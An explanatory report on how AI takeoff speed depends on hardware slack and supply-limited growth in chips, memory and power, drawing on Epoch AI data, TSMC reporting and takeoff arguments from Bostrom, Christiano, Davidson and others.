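# AI takeoff when frontier compute grows only as fast as chip and power supply

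## Hardware slack, takeoff and software progress defined

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Researchers have long argued about how long that period will last and how smooth progress will be, and hardware has always been part of the argument. If a lot of computing power stands idle when crucial software arrives, developers can put all of it behind the new software at once, and AI may advance suddenly. If developers already use nearly all the available advanced chips and powered data centres, they must wait for more chips and power before they can train much larger models. That wait could make takeoff smoother, depending on how much more developers can get out of their existing chips through better software.

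### Compute and its uses

Compute is the calculation that AI chips perform. To train a model, a developer runs very large amounts of text and other data through a neural network, repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its outputs. This takes chips, a building to house and cool them, connections fast enough for them to work as one machine, and electricity. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it (floating-point operations, or FLOP), which equals the number of chips times the speed of each chip times the length of the run.

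Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 100,000 linked Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice. The run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and draws roughly 150 megawatts throughout. The figures in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) imply about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Because developers own many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

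The compute stock is all the AI chips installed and powered at a given time, so a chip in a warehouse with no grid connection does not yet count. If a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents gains another 10 million in a year, it doubles. If it gains 10 million again the next year, it grows by only half, from 20 million to 30 million. To keep the stock doubling every year, the industry has to double its yearly additions. A ceiling on factory output or new power connections therefore slows the stock's growth but does not reduce the number of chips already running.

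Those chips have several uses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how AI companies might slow down or pause, divides a company's compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. In the model, a company at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, which leaves 45 percent for customers. Capability research includes both the final training runs and many smaller trials of new ideas. The compute used for these trials is called experimental compute. It matters for software progress because, as *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) pointed out, faster hardware also speeds up the search for better algorithms by letting researchers run more experiments, and a wider range of them, in the same time.

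### Hardware slack

Hardware slack, usually called hardware overhang or computing overhang in the literature, is computing capacity that exists, or that a developer could buy at once, but that nobody yet uses for the largest AI systems. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave an early statement of the idea in a 2012 essay on the intelligence explosion. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) described a scenario in which computing power keeps doubling for years while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult" to find. When somebody finds them, a huge amount of cheap hardware is already available, and the new AIs spread across it as copies and soon outnumber people.

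Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, lists hardware among several things that could become easy to improve just as AI reaches human level. The online reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the relevant chapter as saying that a project might grow by orders of magnitude merely by buying more machines. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the forecasting project AI Impacts, describes the opposite possibility, in which the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare.

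These early accounts mostly concern running copies of a finished AI, but slack also matters for training the next one. A developer with a million H100-equivalents whose largest training run so far used 50,000 of them could use 500,000 for its next run. That would provide ten times the compute in the same number of days without any new chips. A rival with the same million chips whose last run already used 500,000 could at most double its training compute this way.

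*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term physical headroom for much the same thing. Developers can deploy a capability only once the compute that existing infrastructure can supply, C_phys, reaches the compute that the capability requires, C_req. In the paper's illustration, superhuman AI requires 100 times the compute of human-level AI, after allowing for better algorithms, and physical capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 per year. With no headroom at the start, the hundredfold growth takes ln(100)/0.25, or about 18 years. Tenfold headroom cuts this to about 9 years, and hundredfold headroom removes the wait. The 18 years is not a forecast, since the assumed growth rate is well below recent ones, but the example shows how much slack can affect the wait.

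Readers of Bostrom objected early on that the slack might not exist. One participant in the reading group thought that if hardware is cheap and useful, it would be surprising for a project close to human-level AI not to be using a lot of it already.

### Speed, acceleration and discontinuity

People who call a takeoff "fast" may mean any of three things.

Takeoff speed is the time between two points in AI progress. Bostrom classes a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. *Agreements Have a Clock* measures from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, which takes a company at full speed 18 months. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) mainly counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that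 could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. Davidson's median was three years. He also separates a takeoff in what AI can do from a takeoff in its effects on the world, since regulation, for instance, could keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. Here, takeoff refers to what AI can do.

Acceleration is a change in speed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for it, which Davidson discusses. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The underlying quantity is the ratio between one doubling time and the next. If the world economy doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. The "slow" label can mislead,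 because it would apply to an economy that doubled every year, which would be growing at an unprecedented speed but not accelerating (a ratio of 1).

A discontinuity is a jump in the curve within a very short time. Progress may then continue at its old pace.

Three made-up curves help distinguish these. Each tracks an index of AI capability that starts at 1 and has tripled every year until now.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
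|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady tripling | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| Growth rate doubles each year | 1 | 3 | 27 | 2,187 | 14.3 million |
| Tripling, with one tenfold step just after year 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 270 | 810 |

Progress is smooth if it keeps close to its earlier trend, however steep that trend is. It is sudden if it covers years of the earlier trend in months or less. Steady tripling is smooth, and so is steady tenfold growth each year if the index had always grown at that rate. The tenfold step is sudden because, if it happens within a week, that week brings as much progress as the previous 2.1 years. The accelerating curve is harder to classify because it starts out smooth and becomes sudden without a break to mark the change. The index triples four times in year 3 and eight times in year 4, so by the end a year's worth of the old progress arrives every six or seven weeks.

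Writers also mean different things by continuous progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with the inputs to AI development (computation, research effort and data), but not necessarily with calendar time. If AI took over AI research, the paper says there is a significant chance that capabilities would jump in a short calendar time. That would be consistent with the assumption, because research effort would have jumped too. One person can therefore call the accelerating curve continuous while another calls it sudden, and both can be right. This report uses "smooth" and "sudden" to describe progress over calendar time, because that is the time in which governments and safety researchers have to react.

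### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. It rises as developers improve network designs, training methods and choice of data. In image recognition, the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 system fell 44-fold by 2019. For language models, one estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a threefold gain per year as a conservative figure and mentions estimates of up to sixfold.

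Effective compute combines this with hardware:

E = A × K

K is physical compute, either the operations in a training run or the operations per second of a whole stock. A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a starting date, when A = 1. In the earlier run, K is 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If better methods raise A from 1 to 10, E rises to 3.5 × 10²⁷ with no change in K, and the developer gets the model that the old methods would have produced on ten times the hardware. This tenfold gain takes 2.1 years if A triples every year. If it arrives within a month instead, it is the sudden step in the table's last row. Hardware slack could produce the same step by raising K. A chip shortage rules that out, but it does not by itself rule out a jump in A.

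E has grown in recent years because both K and A have grown. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5-fold in computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold in hardware spending and threefold in algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. On the same figures, if K stopped growing and A kept to its trend, effective compute would still triple every year.

In the formula, E measures effective compute, not capability. Genewein and colleagues note that if each further step in capability requires multiplying E by the same factor, exponential growth in E produces only linear progress. If capability is proportional to E, it grows exponentially too.

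The other is that A may depend on K. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single multiplier with a function f(C): a new method matches what the old one achieves with compute C while using only C/f(C). The team trained small language models with different methods to see whether f stays constant. For most innovations since 2017, f was roughly constant and the gains were small, under tenfold in total. The exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, and the team extrapolates that it was about 77 times as efficient at 2017 compute levels. They estimate that two changes whose benefits depend on scale, the transformer and a better division of compute between model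 size and data, account for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The largest models in these experiments had only about 29 million parameters, so the figures for larger scales are extrapolations. A widely cited estimate of the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 is 22,000-fold. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a good part of that gain came from using more compute with methods that work better at scale. A forecaster therefore can't simply assume that A will keep growing at its old rate when K grows slowly.

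### The question and three answers to it

Views differ on how takeoff would go if K can grow only as fast as the industry adds chips and power. One view is that limited supply smooths takeoff, because no developer has the idle capacity to multiply the size of its largest run overnight. Others hold that software alone can accelerate abruptly, since AI that does AI research would raise A, and a higher A would let the same chips do more research. A third view is that scarce compute slows software research as well, because human and AI researchers have to test their ideas on the same chips.

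## How fast compute can grow when chips and power set the pace

An AI chip adds to the compute stock only after factories have made its processor and memory and joined the two, and a builder has finished a data hall with cooling and a grid connection. Someone has to pay for all this well before any revenue comes in. The stock can grow only as fast as the most constrained of these steps allows.

### From silicon wafer to powered chip

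Manufacturing starts with logic wafers, the silicon discs on which a fabrication plant (fab) prints the circuits that do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory together on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC calls its process CoWoS.

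Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that logic fabrication happens about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaging about 8 weeks before. Installation took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. So when the factories and data center already exist, a wafer can become a working AI chip in roughly four to seven months.

New factories and buildings take much longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

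| Step | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about half a year |
| Building a data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years |
| Building a data centre of more than 1 gigawatt | 1–3 years |
| Building a very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a fab substantially | about 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

Builders sometimes beat these times. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a build time of 2.1 years for gigawatt sites, each of which draws about as much power as a million US homes. Epoch AI counts from the start of construction, which it dates from satellite images of land clearing or from local permits, to the first evidence that the site's total power has reached 1 gigawatt. The figure is approximate because sharp images are sporadic and a site may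 already be at 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts when a filing reveals it.

To see why the tightest link sets the pace, suppose that in one year the industry can make enough logic for 10 million chips, packaging for 8 million and memory for 6 million, and can power 7 million. The stock then grows by 6 million. Extra logic wafers would change nothing. Memory for another 2 million chips would add only 1 million to the stock, because power would run out at 7 million. Companies can expand several links at once, so the lead times in the table overlap, but a surge in demand can't raise supply until the tightest link has expanded. (AI might shorten some of these lead times, a possibility for later.)

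Lead times also lengthen as projects grow. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time, because the company has to move from renting chips to buying them, then to constructing buildings, and eventually to paying for fabs. Investors who want to see returns on one step before they fund the next must wait longer at each step. Epoch calculates that these waits would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

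OpenAI's spending has not slowed in this way so far. It was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch made the calculation. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### The tightest link in late 2026

The worst shortage has moved from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the share of world supply used by the four largest US designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025, they used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. The packaging shortage eased as TSMC raised capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory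 (HBM), and in May 2026 Epoch expected that shortage to last through 2027.

Logic wafers were less of a problem in 2025, when the same four companies used only about 12 percent of the advanced supply. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and network equipment, so an AI company that needed more logic could outbid a phone maker. It could not get more HBM this way, because almost nobody else was buying any.

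*TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026) reports from TSMC's October earnings call that the company's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid to high single-digit percentage annually. AI compute could still triple in a year, partly because AI companies took a larger share of the wafers and each new generation of chips did more calculation. That share can't rise for long, though. If AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year while total supply stood still, its share would go from 12 percent to 96 percent in three years.

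By autumn 2026 advanced logic chips were also scarce. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of packaging and of TSMC's two most advanced types of wafer. In June TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, had told reporters that supply "restrictions are everywhere" and that the machines for making advanced chips were also in short supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October the company forecast that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Wei was less definite, saying that the gap between supply and demand was still large but that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

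TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and is investing $60–64 billion in 2026, but the new factories will take time to add to chip supply. Its second Arizona fab is scheduled for volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and a newly announced fab in Tainan is scheduled for the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

Other observers think power is the tighter limit. In June, Yu (2026) argued in *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* that the problem was getting electricity to data centres on time.

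Before TSMC plans new capacity, it examines its customers' finances, their progress on data centres and the power available to them, and it has sent teams to the United States to check. It concluded that the demand it considers realistic still exceeds what it can make. TSMC has an interest in overstating demand, but it would also be left with idle fabs if it built for demand that didn't arrive.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since companies can ship chips to sites that have power but can't import a grid connection to a site without one. The evidence for late 2026 suggests that chip production is the tightest constraint worldwide, with memory and advanced logic both scarce, though power may be the tightest constraint in some regions.

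Power could become the tighter limit everywhere before 2030. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the AI chips sold so far would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the server and the building. Suppose the total including those was about 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and that computing power per watt improves 1.4-fold a year, about the recent rate at the largest sites. For compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, AI's power supply would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year, reaching roughly 270 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The consultancy McKinsey projects, according to The Information, that demand from all data centres will reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. This rough calculation suggests that either growth in compute will slow or data centres will need far more electricity than McKinsey projects.

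Money is a third possible bottleneck. At an industry panel hosted by The Information, speakers from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and have to finance them first, discussed capital replacing compute as the main bottleneck. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) and came to a different view. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders still supplied or committed almost all of the money, mostly because Broadcom and Google agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped.

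So finance was probably not the tightest constraint in 2026. It may become tighter, since the largest data-centre owners are running out of their own cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June finding that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

### How fast supply is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market soon after ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Companies seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue, using estimated prices and product mixes. Epoch sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's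 next generation, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

Much of this growth comes from spending. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more computing power each year. Together, these rates imply that the computing power added grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49). If spending stopped growing, the computing power added each quarter would grow by only about 50 percent a year, through better chips alone.

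H100-equivalents may also understate growth for some uses, because Epoch counts peak arithmetic speed, while running AI agents depends heavily on memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in a year while ordinary compute grew 2.6-fold.

Individual sites have grown faster than total sales. Since August 2024, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates each site's electrical power from satellite images, permits and company statements, then infers its computing power from the chips the owner mostly uses. The trend is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch repeated the analysis 1,000 times with random errors added to the data, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

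Growth in the largest site has now paused. Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest known site, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch expects nothing meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. QTS Cedar Rapids should then reach 3.5 million in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million in January 2028. Epoch calls this a return to trend, although the central line of its fit would reach about 5 million by then.

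The record for electrical power at one site has grown more slowly than the record for computing power, doubling every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. The difference comes from computing power per watt, which has improved 1.4-fold a year.

### From yearly additions to the total stock

The 2.5-fold figure describes new chips, whereas training runs draw on the whole stock. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock comes to grow at the same rate. Epoch estimates that the industry had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the stock had tripled that year, so about 13.3 million of them were new. Suppose additions now grow exactly 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires any chips:

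| Year | Additions (millions) | Stock at year's end (millions) | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.00× |
| 2026 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 2.67× |
| 2027 | 83.3 | 136.7 | 2.56× |
| 2028 | 208.3 | 345.0 | 2.52× |

The stock is the sum of all past additions. If this year's additions are A and they grow by a factor g each year, last year's were A/g, the year before's A/g², and so on:

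S = A(1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = A × g/(g − 1)

S is therefore a fixed multiple of A, and the two grow at the same rate. With g = 2.5 the multiple is 1.67, so 60 percent of all AI chips are less than a year old. The initial stock soon becomes a negligible share of the total.

A slowdown in additions would reduce the stock's growth rate only gradually. If additions stayed at 83.3 million a year after 2027, the stock would still grow 1.6-fold in 2028 and 1.4-fold in 2029.

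### When the largest run catches up with supply

The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, while the world's supply of compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of the world's compute would double every year. Starting from an illustrative 1 percent, the share would reach 32 percent after five years and pass half after about 5.6 years (log₂ 50). After that, the largest run could grow hardly any faster than the world's total compute.

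One percent is a reasonable starting estimate for the share of operating AI chips used in the largest training run. The largest run on Epoch AI's public record is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Assuming chips take a few months to install, roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. At 40 percent of their peak speed, all of them could have trained Grok 4 in about 22 hours, and 1 percent of them could have trained it in three months.

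The answer depends heavily on both growth rates:

| Years from 1 percent to 50 percent | Supply grows 2.5× a year | Supply grows 2× | Supply grows 1.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run grows 5× a year | 5.6 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Largest run grows 4× | 8.3 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Largest run grows 3× | 21 | 9.6 | 5.6 |

Supply is unlikely to grow 2.5-fold a year for another six years without an economic transformation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If it grew by 70 percent a year for 5.6 years, it would reach about $20 trillion, close to a fifth of what the world produces today. If spending slows but the largest training runs keep growing at the same rate, they will reach the limit of supply sooner.

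A single company would reach this limit sooner. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. On the 5-fold trend, the largest run would outgrow a share of that size in less than four years, even if the company used all its chips for that run.

Companies can temporarily grow faster than the world's chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold in 2025 while the world's tripled. In Epoch's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 percent of the world's computing power. If their share grew by about a third each year, it would reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, they could expand only about as fast as the industry.

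Part of the 5-fold annual growth in training compute has come from longer runs. Epoch AI finds that training times have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, so the number of H100-equivalents used in a run has grown only about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch also calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. To stay on the 5-fold trend after that, developers would have to get all of the growth from more or faster chips.

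The largest training runs may already have fallen behind the trend of 5-fold growth a year. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the record for training compute rose 25-fold, or about 4-fold a year. Another 17 months of growth at 5-fold a year would have produced a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but no run of that size is publicly known. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's database, also finds that the most expensive run by July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. That is a doubling each year, compared with the 3.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch reports for training costs in general.

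The hardware for larger runs already exists. Colossus 2, running at 40 percent of its peak, could complete 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over three months. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, gives a similar figure, 4 × 10²⁷, for the site OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the lack of larger runs to AI companies putting a lot of their compute into experiments to find better training methods before they commit to a very large run. Larger runs may also have taken place in secret. Epoch has had little data on the training of closed models since early 2025, and Poleg's chart has the same gap. The public record therefore no longer supports 5-fold growth, though it can't rule it out. If the largest runs are growing 4-fold or less, they could keep outpacing supply into the 2030s.

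### Why supply grows unevenly

Even when supply sets the pace, compute doesn't grow steadily. The 49 percent yearly gain in computing power per dollar is an average. There was almost no improvement until mid-2024, and then computing power per dollar roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and because many were a more powerful model, their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

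Data centre capacity also grows in jumps, because an owner typically opens a whole building at once. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin went from nothing to about 450,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. A rental contract can produce a similar jump for a single company. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its 2026 deal to rent all of Colossus 1 added about a quarter to its stock.

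These jumps are small next to the trend. Going from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would multiply the single-site record by about 2.5, which is nine months' growth at the usual rate, and it would come after more than a year in which the record did not grow. The extra million H100-equivalents that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter were a few percent of the world's stock. New hardware can therefore give one company several months of ordinary growth in a few weeks, but years of growth would require several such steps at once.

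## The view that supply-limited compute makes takeoff smoother

If new hardware can bring forward months of growth but not years, AI capability shouldn't leap either, provided it depends on compute in a regular way. Written out as steps, the argument is:

1. A developer can multiply the size of its largest training run overnight only if it has hardware slack.
2. Without slack, the largest run grows only as fast as the supply of chips and power.
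3. Capability rises steadily with compute.
4. So capability rises steadily too.

### The 2010 argument about early and late AI

The idea predates today's AI industry. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) started from the common prediction at the time that hardware as powerful as a human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that AI software would follow within two decades after that. They asked how the transition would differ if hardware or software proved to be the harder part.

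Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), argues that if software is fairly easy, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as hardware permits, on roughly the largest computer they can afford. They will have little computing power left for extra copies, so an intelligence explosion can go only as fast as new hardware arrives. If software is hard, more hardware than the AI needs will be available by the time someone solves the software problem, and whoever does can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. Sandberg concluded that an early transition would at first proceed at the pace of Moore's law and a late one would be very sharp. He found it hard to argue coherently for a transition that was both late and smooth.

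Some people have since used this reasoning to defend building advanced AI soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case that a slow takeoff is more likely if advanced AI comes early. But the arrival date matters here only as a rough guide to how much hardware is still unused. An AI that arrives after decades of hardware growth can still be hardware-limited if its developers are already using all the hardware they can get.

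### Slack as a source of jumps

Tom Davidson's model of takeoff supports the first step. In the model, capability rises continuously with effective compute, research spending improves both chips and algorithms, and AI does a growing share of the research. Davidson estimated that AI able to automate all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to automate 20 percent of them, and he gave a 25 percent chance of crossing that gap in under a year. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) explains that these very short takeoffs rely heavily on developers moving a larger fraction of the world's chips into training, which "can only go on for so long". If developers have already made that move before takeoff begins, the fastest scenarios lose one of their main causes.

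However, the number of running copies of a model can jump, just as training runs can. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy, so a developer that has just finished training has enough hardware to run many copies. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* uses 10¹⁵ operations per second as a standard median estimate for the human brain. If an AI researcher needed that much, 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed could run 40,000 such researchers. Even with no idle chips, the developer could do this by switching its chips from training to running copies.

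In a shortage, the chips used to run more AIs would otherwise train the next model, run experiments or serve customers, and Davidson expects the supply of chips to be the key bottleneck on how many AIs can run. Still, the lack of spare compute prevents a sudden increase in training compute more reliably than it prevents a sudden increase in AI labour.

### From chip supply to the size of runs

Developers in 2026 appear to have little spare compute. Albergotti's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (2026) reported that people at several leading laboratories feared they had bought too little compute, a few months after commentators had worried about a bubble. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites rental prices for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling but then began to rise sharply, a change that would be unusual if newer chips were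 sitting idle.

Newman also describes slack further up the supply chain. Before ChatGPT, the industry was making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and its factories could switch to AI chips quickly. AI could therefore grow much faster than chip manufacturing as a whole. Newman expects this slack to run down over the next few years. He thinks the resulting crunch may slow progress in AI but will not stop it, and that AI's contribution to its own development may make up for the lost growth.

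Developers have an economic reason to use slack before it can build up. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half that sum to train a slightly weaker AI, which would already be hugely profitable. On this reasoning, very powerful AI arrives before overwhelmingly powerful AI, and investors have already paid for much of the hardware by the time the overwhelmingly powerful AI arrives. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

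Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime proponent of fast takeoff, replied in 2021 that the slightly weaker AI may not produce the result that persuades a company to invest heavily. He sketched one scenario in which a laboratory gets excited about a promising system and puts ten times as much GPU time behind it. That scenario depends on spare computing capacity, because a laboratory that already runs its chips at capacity would have to take them from other work.

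Epoch AI's argument about lead times suggests that a company could not achieve a sudden jump in compute by spending more. An economic model called GATE implies that it would be optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI at once, a result Epoch considers dubious. A thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn, so investors prefer smaller steps. When Sam Altman of OpenAI sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Each tenfold step also adds about a year of lead time, so growth should slow gradually as projects get larger.

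Epoch acknowledges some weaknesses in this argument. Better benchmarks might show investors what a model is worth before it reaches the market, so they would not have to wait for revenue. The added delay per step could also be half as long as estimated.

A bigger difficulty for the smoothing view is that the lead-time argument applies to a developer's total compute, not to the share used for a single training run. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers gave training a larger share of their chips. Chips could also move between companies, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An industry with no idle chips can therefore still produce a training run that grows faster than supply by taking chips from other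 uses. High utilisation alone doesn't show that there is no slack, though how much compute a developer could shift this way is a separate question.

### From compute to capability

Sandberg's own evidence for a link between hardware and capability was mixed. He and Shulman found that faster computers had helped a good deal in chess, text processing and computer vision. Yet machine intelligence had not improved as radically as hardware capacity, which had grown a billionfold since 1970, or the number of people in computer science, which had grown twentyfold.

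Large language models have made the link much easier to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the 50 percent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

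Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this trend into a model of what happens when compute grows more slowly. Let Y be the time horizon, K training compute, X experimental compute and A algorithmic efficiency. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × K)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

The first equation makes the horizon a function of effective compute. In the second, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing the second equation by A gives A's growth rate, which is proportional to X^λ/A^β. This rate is constant when X^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as X.

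Suppose also that a 1 percent rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ percent, and that training and experimental compute both grow at rate g. Then:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be 0.95 from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, ten times the research compute gives a horizon nearly eight times as long. If compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale, from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold, the horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

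The result depends on γ staying constant, so Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each developed with nearly the same methods at different scales. Horizons rose with training compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the variation within them, or 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between size and data.

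This is decent evidence that capability, by this measure, rises steadily with scale when methods stay the same. But it comes from only two families, and the line flattens somewhat at the top. It also can't show what happens when methods change.

### The projected delays and the data since

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the length of tasks AI can complete, using OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030. In these projections, compute stays close to its earlier trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. The resulting forecast is that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

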